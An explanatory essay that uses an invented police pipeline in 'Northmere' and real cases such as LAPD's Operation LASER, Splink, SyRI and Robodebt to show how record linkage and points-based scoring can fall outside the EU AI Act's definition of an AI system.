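# How data-fusion systems built from unregulated parts fall outside AI rules

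## What a data-fusion pipeline does and where the law tests it

Data fusion means combining information from several sources so that the result is more useful than any one of them. Engineers use the term for sensors, and it now also covers databases about people. A data-fusion pipeline is a chain of software that joins records from several sources, links the ones about the same person or thing, analyses them and passes a result to a user. For example, a police force might join its arrest records to a city's housing register, work out which entries concern the same person, score those people and print a list. Welfare agencies, lenders and armies run pipelines too, and the police are building bigger ones. *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (Computer Weekly, 2026) describes British police forces' plans to pool their intelligence, using tools under development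 with Palantir, an American data-analysis company.

Most new law on software concerns artificial intelligence. In *Are We Regulating the Right Digital Systems?*, Bello y Villarino, Weatherall and colleagues (2025) observe that almost all existing or proposed frameworks apply only where AI is involved, so "involves AI" in effect serves as a proxy for "puts people at risk". This proxy suits a pipeline poorly, because a database is not AI on anyone's definition, nor is a sum of points, and a part that is AI may well do something routine. A pipeline can therefore lead police to visit someone's home even though none of its components (its separable parts) would trigger a rule on its own. Whether a rule covers the pipeline depends on what the rule requires and on whether officials apply it to one part or to the whole.

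### The Northmere pipeline

Northmere is an invented city of a million people. Its police force runs a pipeline with six parts.

1. Joined registers. Police records of arrests and stops sit beside the city's benefits register, which has one entry per resident, and its housing register, which adds addresses and rent arrears. The two city registers share a client number, so joining them is trivial. The police records do not carry that number.
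2. Record linkage. Software compares each person in the police records with the residents in the city registers and decides which entries concern the same person. An analyst set by hand how much each agreement (same surname, same birth date) should count.
3. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The police hold home addresses only on scanned charge sheets, and the model copies the address from each scan into a column that the linkage software can use. It does nothing else.
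4. A points rule: five points for each arrest for a violent offence in the past two years, five for being on probation, three for rent arrears and one for each recorded stop. The rule flags anyone with ten points or more.
5. A ranked map, which sorts the flagged people by points and plots them at their current addresses.
6. An officer, who looks at the map and decides whom to visit.

Most of this pipeline has a real counterpart. The language model has one in ELITE, a US immigration-enforcement tool, according to the *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* entry in the US Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory. The closest match to the whole pipeline is Operation LASER, which the Los Angeles police launched in one district in 2011 and had extended to 16 of their 21 areas by the time of an official review. *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies*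 (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, describes how the part aimed at individuals worked. Analysts read arrest reports and interview cards each day for anything involving violence or a gun. They looked up the people they found on a Palantir platform that gave a single point of access to national, state, county and departmental databases. They then added up points, with five each for gang membership, parole or probation, any earlier arrest with a handgun, and a violent crime on the record, and one for each "quality police contact" in the last two years. The twelve people with the most points went on the area's list of "Chronic Offenders", which the area's commanding officer approved, and officers followed up with letters, door knocks and checks on parole conditions. A separate strand used a heat map of gun crime to choose zones for extra patrols.

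Nothing in that scoring needed machine learning. An analyst could have done the sums on paper, provided somebody had first brought the records together.

### How record linkage works

Linking two files is easy when both carry the same reliable number for each person. Otherwise, the software has to infer from other evidence which records belong to the same person. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) traces the first automatic solution to 1959, when Newcombe and colleagues matched 34,138 birth records from British Columbia against 114,471 marriage records. They found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of the links they made were wrong. Ten years later, Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter developed the procedure into a formal theory, which is still the standard statistical method.

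The calculation starts with two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because clerks mistype and people move house or marry, so it mostly measures data quality. The second, u, is the probability that the field agrees by coincidence when the records belong to different people. As the tutorial *m and u values* (2023) explains, a field with many possible values, such as first name, has a far lower u than a field such as gender. The ratio m/u is how many times more common agreement is among true matches than among records of different people. The match weight is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, log2(m/u), so each additional unit of weight doubles the odds of a match, and the software can add up the weights of the fields.

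Here are the analyst's figures for Northmere.

| Field that agrees | m | u | m/u | Match weight, log2(m/u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | 6.57 |
| Birth date | 0.97 | 0.001 | 970 | 9.92 |
| Address | 0.80 | 0.0005 | 1,600 | 10.64 |

For any one person in the police records, exactly one of the million residents in the city registers is the same person. Before any comparison, the odds that a given entry is the right one are therefore 1 to 999,999, which is a weight of −19.93. If the entry agrees on surname and birth date, that adds 6.57 and 9.92 and brings the total to −3.44. The odds are then 2 to the power −3.44, or about 0.092, which gives a probability of 0.092/1.092, or about 8%. If the address agrees too, the total rises to 7.20, the odds to about 147 to 1 and the probability to about 99%.

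Counting people gives the same answer. In a city of a million, about ten strangers share both the surname and the birth date of the person the police are looking for (999,999 × 0.01 × 0.001). That leaves the police with about eleven candidates and no way to choose among them. Only one stranger in 2,000 also shares the address, so adding the address almost certainly eliminates all ten.

These numbers are made up, and the 8% is sensitive to them. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the open-source linkage library Splink, puts the chance that two random people share a birth date at about 0.01% for a population spread evenly over thirty years, a tenth of the figure in the table. With that value, the two-field match comes out at 48% instead of 8%. Northmere's higher figure allows for police files in which clerks entered 1 January because nobody knew the real date. With either figure, the address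 settles whether the records match.

The adding-up is valid only if agreement on one field does not make agreement on another more likely, both among true matches and, separately, among non-matches. Relatives violate this independence assumption. Suppose one of the ten strangers is a twin who lives at the same address. Then, among non-matching entries that already agree on surname and birth date, the address agrees in one case out of ten, rather than the one in 2,000 listed in the table. The ratio m/u for the address falls from 1,600 to 8, and the probability of a match falls from 99% to about 42%. The software would still report 99% because it uses the table's figure.

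According to a footnote in the tutorial *Maths of Fellegi Sunter* (2021), the assumption is rarely true, but these models perform well even when it fails. However, Binette and Steorts cite a 2019 comparison in which modelling the dependence between fields improved accuracy where the fields discriminated poorly between people, and made little difference where they discriminated well. Errors are therefore concentrated among people who have little data recorded about them or who share a name and a home with somebody else.

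Fellegi and Sunter's method has two thresholds. Pairs of records above the upper one become links, pairs below the lower one do not, and a clerk reviews those in between. The next part of the pipeline usually receives the links without their probabilities. If Northmere's police records cover 50,000 people and every link has a 99.3% probability of being correct, about 350 people will be linked to a stranger's rent arrears. Binette and Steorts warn that an analysis that ignores the uncertainty of the linkage will be overconfident.

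The UK's Ministry of Justice, which wrote Splink, runs this method on live records. According to the ministry's *Splink Master Record*, an entry in a government register of algorithms, Splink links people across court, prison and probation files, mostly without human involvement, and treats any pair above a set probability as one person. In a pilot in Essex, staff use it to find the police identification numbers of people on probation and send those numbers to the police each day to check whether anyone has been arrested. One difference from Northmere will matter to lawyers. Splink estimates m and u from the data, by alternately guessing which pairs match and re-estimating the probabilities from that guess, whereas Northmere's analyst typed them in. The arithmetic after that step is identical.

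The address gives the pipeline an ability that no single part has, so an inspector who examined the parts one at a time would miss it. The housing register contains tenancies but no arrests, the police file contains arrests but no rents, the language model copies text, and the table of weights is a few numbers. Together, they let an officer pick one resident out of a million and link that resident's rent arrears to an arrest record.

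### From linked records to a list of people

The points rule adds a second kind of error, which follows from the same arithmetic. If 1,000 of Northmere's million residents keep an illegal gun, and the rule flags 90% of them and only 1% of the other 999,000, it flags 900 people rightly and 9,990 wrongly. About one in twelve of the people flagged has an illegal gun. A flag multiplies the odds that someone has one by 90 (90% over 1%), much as an agreeing surname multiplies the odds of a match by 95, but the odds start at 1 to 999, so a flag raises them only to about 1 to 11. Even if the rule wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a thousand, it would list 999 wrong names beside the 900 right ones.

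The map and its ranking fix this only if the people ranked highest are more likely to keep a gun than those ranked lower. There is no assurance of that when an analyst has chosen the points by intuition. The two errors also compound each other, because a false link can add the three points for arrears that put someone over the threshold.

Los Angeles offers some evidence of how a ranked list works in practice, though it is hard to interpret. According to Techdirt's *LAPD Watchdog Says Department's Data-Based Policing Is Producing Nothing But Wasted Time*, the Inspector General found that 44% of the listed "Chronic Offenders" had no arrest or only one for violent crime, and that about half had none for gun crime. Techdirt blamed a loop in which stops earn points and points bring more stops. This was possible, since each "quality" contact earned a point. But the Inspector General also found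 that most people on the lists had few if any actual contacts with the police afterwards, so the loop cannot have been the main cause. Loose and inconsistent selection is a better explanation. Of the eight areas the Inspector General's staff visited, two did not use the points, and five picked people on informal referrals from officers. The program's documents did not define a quality contact or say how to decide that somebody was a gang member. The department suspended this part of the program in August 2018.

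People are also parts of a pipeline, and what they do can differ considerably from the design. This matters legally because several rules depend on how much the officer at the end relies on what the software shows.

### Four tests a rule may contain

A lawyer has to answer up to four questions to determine whether a rule covers the Northmere pipeline. A "no" to any of the first three, or a "yes" to the last, usually settles whether it does.

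The EU's 2024 AI Act covers "AI systems", roughly machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. Australian government agencies apply a similar test when they publish statements about their use of AI. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026) shows that they consistently leave out rules-based systems. According to the paper, this follows the standards but has an odd result. Suppose a data scientist in Northmere trains a model on old cases, sees that rent arrears predict trouble, writes a rule that adds three points for arrears, and deletes the model. The fixed rule is out of scope, but it still carries whatever was wrong with the old cases. The agencies' test misses this risk because it looks at how a system runs, not where its logic came from.

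One legal test is whether a system's use is on a list. The EU AI Act places most of its heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of their role in a regulated product, such as a safety component, and others because their intended purpose is listed in Annex III. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) points out that the provider, broadly the party that develops a system and supplies it under its own name, specifies that purpose in its own documentation. A vendor who sells Northmere its linkage software for "data quality" has described a use that is not on any list. Export controls also work from lists, but of goods, software and technology.

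One test is whether the output weighs enough in the decision. US federal rules reserve their strictest treatment for AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people. The EU AI Act has a similar test. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the systems on the Annex III list as only initially high-risk, because the Act allows exceptions and leaves part of the assessment to the provider or the organisation using the system. The choice between assessing the part and assessing the whole matters most at this test. In Northmere, the addresses that the language model copies are a minor input to the officer's decision, but the position on the map may be nearly the whole basis for it. The Ministry of Justice has applied the same reasoning to a real system, Splink. It has no complaints procedure specific to Splink, on the ground that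 Splink "does not directly make decisions about individuals". That is true, but the ministry also names linkage errors as the first risk of using Splink, and a person whose record is wrongly merged has to complain about some other part of the justice system and rely on somebody there to trace the fault back.

The fourth question is whether the actor or the sector is exempt. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, or to those developed solely for scientific research. If Northmere's vendor sold the same six parts to an army for military use only, the Act would not apply, whatever the answers to the first three questions.

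Few rules contain all four tests. Canada's directive on automated decision-making in its federal government has no AI test, which makes it the standout exception in Bello y Villarino and colleagues' survey.

### Three kinds of trigger

A rule's trigger is the condition that makes it apply. A component-level trigger is met only if a single part has the relevant property on its own. A system-level trigger applies to the assembled system. A function-based trigger depends on what the system does or whom it affects, regardless of the technique it uses.

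Suppose Northmere's city council orders an outside audit of "any software that uses a trained model to score individuals". If the auditors examine each part separately, the order applies to none of them. The language model is trained but doesn't score individuals, the points rule scores individuals but isn't a trained model, and the registers, linkage table and map neither contain a trained model nor score anyone. If the auditors examine the pipeline as a whole, the order applies, because the pipeline contains a trained model and scores individuals. Whether the order covers the pipeline therefore depends on whether "software" refers to each part or to the whole.

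If the police replaced the language model with clerks who typed in the addresses, nothing would change for the people on the map, except that the list might take longer to produce. But the pipeline would no longer contain a trained model, so the order would not cover it even on the second reading. A system-level trigger closes the gap only while some part of the system still has the property that triggers the rule.

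A function-based order might cover "any software that helps an officer choose whom to visit", which would include both versions. But an order about software that *decides* whom to visit would miss Northmere, because the officer decides. Canada's federal government chose the wider wording. Its definition, which Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* reproduces, covers any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision makers", with rules-based systems among the examples. Read literally, it also covers a clerk's spreadsheet.

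*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) sorts existing definitions by whether they describe what an AI system consists of, what it does or how it does it. Legal definitions do not fit neatly into one of these three kinds, but the word "infers" in the EU definition describes how a system works. Inference can be present in one part of a pipeline and absent from the part that matters.

A gap arises when the assembled pipeline affects people in the way a rule exists to control, but whatever officials examine under that rule, whether a part or the whole, lacks the property that would trigger it. Deliberate exemptions, such as the military one, also leave people unprotected, but they are a separate case because legislators chose them. Another separate case is a rule that applies, but only to the wrong part. For example, an auditor who checked Northmere's language model for misread addresses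 would be doing what the law required but would never see the three points for rent arrears.

Splitting here means dividing a system, or its description, into parts so that none meets the trigger, whether or not anyone intends it. Northmere could end up split simply because it bought the linkage, the language model and the map from three vendors under three contracts. Compliance costs can also give firms a reason to split systems on purpose. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, and they expect firms to look for ways to follow the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. They suggest that a firm might put a person between the AI and the result, then argue that the system has no autonomy and so is not an AI system, although people tend to over-rely on such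 systems' advice. They also give a precedent for avoiding a definition based on technique. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to get similar plants that did not legally count as modified. They acknowledge having little documented evidence of such behaviour under the AI Act so far. Accidental splitting needs no evidence of motive, because the registers already belonged to different agencies.

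The best available measure of how much an AI test misses comes from Australia. Bello y Villarino and colleagues assessed 163 automated decision-making systems that New South Wales government agencies were using or developing in early 2024 against the state's AI assessment framework and the EU AI Act. Three-fifths of the systems rated high-risk under the state framework did not meet the EU's definition of AI, the first of four tests. This figure comes from a single state and depends on definitions that the researchers found hard to apply to real systems, so a different team might find a noticeably higher or lower share.

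## The EU AI Act's first test: is the pipeline an AI system?

Suppose Northmere is in an EU country. Its pipeline can be high-risk under the AI Act only if it is an "AI system" as defined in Article 3(1). The European Commission, the EU's executive body, puts this test first in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) and notes that some automated decision-making systems will fail it. The Act's bans on certain practices also cover only AI systems. If the pipeline fails the test, the police have no duties under the Act for running it, although the maker of the language model may still have some.

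Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and may adapt after deployment. To meet its stated or unstated objectives, it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they must be able to influence physical or virtual environments. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), first published in February and formally adopted on 29 July, divide this definition into seven elements. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

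Northmere's pipeline meets six of the seven elements without much argument. It runs on machines, and its objective is to find people for police to visit. It need not adapt after deployment, because the word "may" makes that element optional. Its list of names is a recommendation, and it influences the physical world by sending police to people's doors. Firms might hope to dispute autonomy by placing a person between the software and the result, as Yew and colleagues predicted, but the Commission's reading excludes only systems that work under full manual control. A system still has enough autonomy if people type in every input by hand, provided that it then produces an output that nobody controlled or specified exactly.

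That leaves inference, which the Commission treats as the essential difference between AI and other software. In *Recital 12* of the Act's preamble, inference means both the process of obtaining outputs, which happens mostly while a system is in use, and the ability to derive models or algorithms from data, which matters mostly while somebody is building it. The Commission puts the weight on the building stage. This makes sense, because any program obtains outputs from inputs, so a test based on that alone would include pocket calculators. The builder must have used an AI technique to arrive at the system's method. Recital 12 names two families of technique, machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" that infer from knowledge somebody has encoded. A system that learned once and has not changed since still counts, because the elements of the definition need not all be present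 at every stage of its life.

### What the Commission leaves out

Under Recital 12, the definition should not cover "simpler traditional software systems" or systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Paragraphs 40 to 51 of the Commission's guidelines describe five groups of excluded software.

- Mathematical optimisation. These systems speed up or approximate long-established calculations. One example is a learned model that approximates the physics of clouds so that a weather forecast runs faster.
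- Basic data processing. These systems follow fixed instructions with no "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage. The Commission's example is a database query for everyone who bought a certain product last month.
- Descriptive analysis and visualisation. A sales dashboard shows totals and trends but does not recommend which products to promote.
- Classical heuristics. These are rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer, as in a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by a formula its programmers wrote.
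- Simple prediction. A shop might forecast tomorrow's sales as the average of past sales.

The Commission's main reason is that such software has only a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust its own output, even where it infers "in a narrow manner". The Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, listed general statistical methods among the AI techniques in an annex. Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer*, recounts that critics objected because the list would have covered a great deal of conventional software. According to *EU AI Act unpacked #23*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, some companies feared that automated systems they had run for years would accidentally fall under the Act, and the Commission adopted its case-by-case approach in response.

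The Commission also notes that the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the Act, because duties apply only to the riskiest uses and a few others. This was probably meant to reassure, but it weakens the case for a narrow definition. The maker of a harmless sales tool gains very little from an exclusion if the tool would face no requirements even as an AI system. The exclusions matter mainly for software with a listed purpose, such as welfare, credit or policing, which would otherwise go on to the Act's second test.

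### Human-written rules on both sides of the line

An expert system is a program that applies rules collected from specialists. Recital 12 seems both to exclude it, because people wrote all its rules, and to include it, because it draws conclusions from encoded knowledge. The Commission's guidelines make this conflict sharper. Paragraph 39 counts expert systems as AI, together with programs that "reason" through operations such as "sorting, searching, matching, chaining" and apply predefined rules to new situations. Paragraph 46 excludes systems that operate on fixed human-programmed rules, such as database software that sorts or filters. A database that sorts records by a rule therefore fits both paragraphs.

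The guidelines contain other conflicts of this kind. Paragraph 39 includes "search and optimisation methods", but paragraph 48 excludes a chess program that works by searching. Paragraph 39 also gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, but paragraph 55 mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how to tell the two apart.

The best way to reconcile these passages is to read paragraph 46 as excluding only software that does no "learning, reasoning or modelling". A program made of human rules is then AI if it reasons with them. Suppose a welfare system has one rule that a tenant registered at two addresses may be subletting, and another that anyone who may be subletting and claims housing benefit needs a check. The software combines them and flags a claimant, although neither rule mentions two addresses and housing benefit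 together. This chaining is arguably reasoning. But a programmer could merge the two rules into one that flags exactly the same people, and the software would then look like basic data processing. On this reading, the legal result could depend on how the programmer wrote the code.

A system can be an AI system under the EU AI Act even if nothing in it learned from data. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, leaves the definition in Article 3(1) unchanged. It also restates that, for high-risk AI systems that do not involve training a model, the Act's data-quality duties apply only to the data used for testing. This rule would have no purpose if every AI system had to contain a trained model.

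### Northmere's parts, one at a time

The table applies the guidelines to each part of the pipeline. The numbers are paragraphs of the guidelines.

| Part | Reason to count it as AI | Reason to exclude it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined registers | "Searching" and "matching" (39) | Database that sorts and filters (46) | Not AI |
| Record linkage with hand-set weights | Matching that uses an expert's encoded knowledge (39); estimates an unknown fact (54) | Fixed human-programmed formula (46) | Unclear |
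| Language model | Deep learning (38) | None | AI, once it has working software around it |
| Points rule | Applies predefined rules to new cases (39) | Fixed human-programmed rules (46) | Probably not AI |
| Ranked map | Suggests whom to visit first (57) | Sorts by a fixed rule (46) | Probably not AI |
| Officer | None | Not a machine | Not AI |

Of the hand-built parts, the linkage software is the most likely to qualify as an AI system. It uses an analyst's judgement about how much a shared surname should count to estimate whether two records belong to the same person. This fits the Commission's definition of a prediction as an estimate of an unknown value from known ones. The points rule makes no estimate, because it gives a fixed result for each combination of arrests, probation, arrears and stops, and a printed table of those results could replace it.

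The Commission excludes dashboards because they only present information, and its sales example partly because it recommends nothing. Northmere's map is harder to exclude because it puts people in order for a visit, which is close to a recommendation. However, the map probably still falls outside the definition, because a fixed rule produces its order and the Commission accepts that ordinary software also makes recommendations.

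### The dispute over logistic regression

Northmere's analyst chose the points by intuition. A statistician might instead fit them to past cases by logistic regression, which finds the weight for each factor that best predicts a yes-or-no outcome and converts the weighted sum into a probability. After rounding, the officer would still see a few points per factor and a threshold, but the numbers would come from data. Lenders commonly build credit scores this way, so the method's legal status matters to them.

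In paragraph 42, the Commission excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that accelerate and approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". On a quick reading, this excludes regression itself. Bertuzzi (2025) reported it that way for the legal news service MLex in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, and wrote that the financial sector, most notably banks, had asked for the exclusion.

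The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, disagreed a day later in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It was responding to the February version, but the July text keeps the wording it criticised. ICCL reads the exclusion as applying only where regression serves to optimise something else. In paragraph 45, the Commission distinguishes improving a system's computational performance from adjusting its "decision making models". ICCL argues that a regression that helps decide who gets a public benefit does the latter, so it falls within the definition. The Commission's own examples give this some support, since it lists fraud-detection systems trained on labelled transactions as AI without specifying which technique they use.

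ICCL also found a contradiction. Under Recital 12, the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing, but in paragraph 42 the Commission writes that the excluded models have this capacity and yet do not go beyond basic data processing. The Commission adds that long use of a system may indicate that it is basic, reasoning that ICCL called bizarre. *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, by the law firm Linklaters, also describes long use as "hardly a principled basis" for drawing the line.

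Later in 2025, the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) took a similar position in *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on interviews with developers, users and experts. FRA recommends reading the definition of an AI system broadly enough to cover systems of low complexity. It argues that simple systems, including ones that use logistic regression, can discriminate and can perform as well as complex ones. It also reports a concern that developers will relabel AI as traditional software, but documents no case of this. The point about discrimination is stronger, because bias in old records passes into a model's fitted weights however few there are.

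Poretschkin sorts the disputed cases by how much data influence a system's method, on a scale of five levels. At level 0, people fix the method completely. At level 1, data determine the numbers in a formula that people chose, as in plain logistic regression. At level 2, data also determine which of the options people listed the system uses, such as which factors to include. At level 3, data determine part of the structure, such as where to divide incomes into bands. At level 4, which includes language models, data also determine the features the system works with. Poretschkin places level 0 outside the definition and levels 3 and 4 inside it. Levels 1 and 2 remain uncertain because paragraph 42 can be read either way.

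To try this out, Poretschkin built two credit scorecards from the same public file of 150,000 borrowers. Both used logistic regression. An algorithm chose the bands and the factors for one card, and people chose them for the other. The results were almost the same:

| | Algorithm chose the bands | People chose the bands |
|---|---|---|
| Points for one payment 30–59 days late | −13 | −14 |
| Points for two or more | −28 | −29 |
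| Chance of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| Level | 3 | 1 |

Under this scheme, the card on the left is an AI system and the card on the right may not be. A borrower with two late payments could not tell which card the bank had used, yet the law might protect that borrower in only one case. The two cards divided income differently, and a real pair might differ more because lenders usually work with larger files.

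Northmere's linkage is at level 0 when it uses weights that an analyst typed in. If the police switch to Splink, which estimates the weights from the records, linkage moves to level 1 and into the disputed zone, even though the arithmetic is the same. The rule that a data scientist copied from a model, and kept after deleting the model, is also hard to classify. Australian agencies would ignore it, but it might count as AI in the EU because the Commission considers the building stage. Poretschkin thinks that small human adjustments leave the inference intact, but that entirely replacing the choices derived from the data destroys it. The rule could therefore still be AI if the three points for rent arrears came from the model, but probably not if the scientist saw that arrears mattered and then picked the number three.

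### Whether one learned part makes the whole pipeline an AI system

The language model that copies addresses is AI on any reading, but it is less clear whether that makes the pipeline around it an AI system.

There is a good textual case that the whole pipeline is an AI system. Article 3(1) defines a system, and the Commission writes that the machines involved can include many hardware and software components. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, models are essential components of AI systems but are not AI systems on their own, and need additions such as a user interface. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* quotes an official guidance document that treats a voice translator as one AI system made of three models, which transcribe, translate and speak. Paragraph 46 excludes only systems that involve no learning at any stage, so it does not exclude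 the pipeline as a whole, which involves learning in at least one stage.

Poretschkin goes furthest, giving a whole system the level of its highest part and arguing that an assessor has to look at the complete workflow. In the scorecards, for example, the software that divides incomes into bands makes no prediction, so it isn't an AI system by itself. The regression that follows, in which an algorithm also picks the factors, is only at level 2. An assessor who checked the two separately would therefore miss that data had shaped the structure of the score. By this rule, Northmere's pipeline would be at level 4 because of its language model.

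The rule fits Northmere less well than it fits the scorecards. The scorecard's algorithm helps determine how many points each person gets, whereas Northmere's language model supplies a fact to a method that people designed, and clerks could supply the same fact. Article 3(1) concerns a system that infers *how* to generate its outputs, and nothing in the pipeline infers how to rank people. Under Recital 12, an AI system can also be a component of a product, so the address copier could be a small AI system inside ordinary software.

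The Commission's weather example in paragraph 43 is the closest thing to a precedent, and it counts against the broad reading. In that example, machine learning estimates parameters for an established physics model, and the Commission places the whole system outside the definition. An address copier that feeds an established matching formula looks rather similar. But the Commission excludes the weather system because learning only improves its computational performance, whereas a misread address in Northmere can put the wrong person on the map, since agreement on the address raises a match from 8% to 99%.

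Yew and colleagues anticipated this arrangement, which they call "reverse AI-washing". A firm puts a layer of rules or traditional software on top of an AI component so that the product appears to fall within an exclusion. One of their examples is AI that prepares input data for later rules, as happens in Northmere. They argue that the AI's errors then pass into the rules and the risk may be no smaller.

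The Act establishes that an AI system may have many parts and that a model alone is not an AI system, but it gives no test for where a system ends. The Commission tells assessors to examine the "specific architecture and functionality of a given system", but somebody must first decide what the system is, and in practice the provider does. A vendor who sells all the software as one product under one name would find it hard to argue that the language model is a separate tool. If the police bought the parts separately, each supplier could describe its own part as a system, and the address copier might be the only one that counts as AI, and so the only one the Act's second test would examine.

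### SyRI: a technique that outsiders could not check

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) was a Dutch government instrument for detecting fraud in benefits, taxes and labour law. The courts stopped it before the AI Act existed, so applying Article 3(1) to it is hypothetical, but useful because its purpose was so close to Northmere's.

The facts come mainly from The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). Two or more public bodies, such as municipalities, the tax administration and the benefits agencies, could ask the responsible minister to run a project linking their files. The law allowed a wide range of data, including work, tax, housing, fines, property and reasons for exclusion from benefits. OpenGlobalRights, a human-rights commentary site, counts 17 categories and says a private foundation linked the files, replaced names with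 codes and analysed the data with a risk model. The result was a "risk report", which meant that a person or company was worth investigating. The people concerned received no separate notice of the report. The government had launched five projects under this law since 2015.

Linking data in this way did not require machine learning. In a predecessor project that began in 2005, officials compared water companies' consumption figures with the living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. Presumably, a household that used too little or too much water for its declared size would stand out. The later risk model may have been a longer list of such comparisons, or a model trained on past fraud cases.

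Nobody outside the government could find out which. A coalition of rights groups and two individuals sued the state. According to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Technology and Human Rights* (2019), a commentary on the hearing, the claimants described SyRI as large-scale data mining and profiling. They complained that neither they nor the court could assess what it did, because the risk model was secret and the law did not restrict the methods. Human Rights Watch (2020) reports that the government refused at the hearing to disclose meaningful information about how SyRI drew its conclusions. The court could therefore establish what the law permitted but not what the software did. According to a summary by ESCR-Net, a network of human-rights organisations, the court found that SyRI could become a "deep learning" system, since the agencies could adjust the risk models as they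 went along.

The court didn't need to resolve this. On 5 February 2020 it ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because the use of SyRI was not transparent or verifiable enough for the law to strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy. Under Article 3(1) of the AI Act, the missing fact would have been close to decisive. A risk model trained on past cases would be an AI system, like the Commission's example of fraud detection. If officials chose the indicators by hand, SyRI would fall into the disputed area between paragraphs 39 and 46.

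Secrecy would have been a bigger obstacle under the AI Act for another reason. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to write technical documentation, so a provider that concludes its software is not AI has no such duty. Careful companies will record why they consider a system out of scope, as Freshfields advises, but a regulator who doubts that conclusion may find little documentation to check.

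### Robodebt: harm from an average

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It ran from 2015 to 2019, before the AI Act, and its central calculation was a division.

Australia's welfare agency assessed benefits by the fortnight, while the tax office held each person's earnings as a total for a longer period, often the whole year. The scheme compared the two sets of records for discrepancies. If a person did not supply payslips or other proof, the scheme divided the tax office's total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's earnings for each one.

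Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and lives on benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. The annual total is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified rate), the apparent overpayment is A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, although the real overpayment is zero. The method was roughly accurate for people with steady jobs, but many people on benefits have irregular work, so the error fell on those the scheme was most likely to examine.

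In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement with the scheme's victims. According to the judgment, the government had raised at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the social security legislation, and that the proposal sent to Cabinet did not convey this warning.

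If Robodebt ran in the EU today, it would meet the same six elements of Article 3(1) as Northmere's pipeline. It ran on machines, it calculated debts with little human involvement, and its output reached people as demands for money. It would almost certainly fail on inference, because nobody trained anything. That puts it at level 0 on Poretschkin's scale, where even the broad reading of logistic regression does not help. The Commission also gives calculating an average as an example in two of the groups it excludes. The only remaining argument for coverage is paragraph 39, which refers to "matching" and predefined rules, but a lawyer relying on it would have to show that dividing by 26 is a form of reasoning.

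The AI Act was never meant to deal with unlawful debt collection, and ordinary law did eventually stop Robodebt. In November 2019, in a case Deanna Amato brought over her own debt, the government conceded that it had no lawful basis for the debt. But this came more than four years after the scheme began, and an obligation to test the system on people with irregular incomes would have exposed the fault quickly. The Royal Commission's recommendations on technology covered automation in general. Holmes proposed a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear route to review, a plain-language explanation of how each process works, and business rules and algorithms open to independent experts.

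## The EU AI Act's second test: is the use high-risk?

Suppose Northmere's pipeline passes the first test because a court accepts that its language model makes the whole chain an AI system. The AI Act's heavy duties, such as documentation, data quality and human oversight, still apply only if the system is high-risk. Article 6(2) makes a system high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. It names particular uses within each area, and any other use is not high-risk under this route, however harmful. The Commission can add uses through secondary legislation.

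For the police, point 6 of the annex lists five uses:

- (a) assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime
- (b) lie detection
- (c) evaluating how reliable evidence is
- (d) assessing a person's risk of offending or reoffending
- (e) profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes

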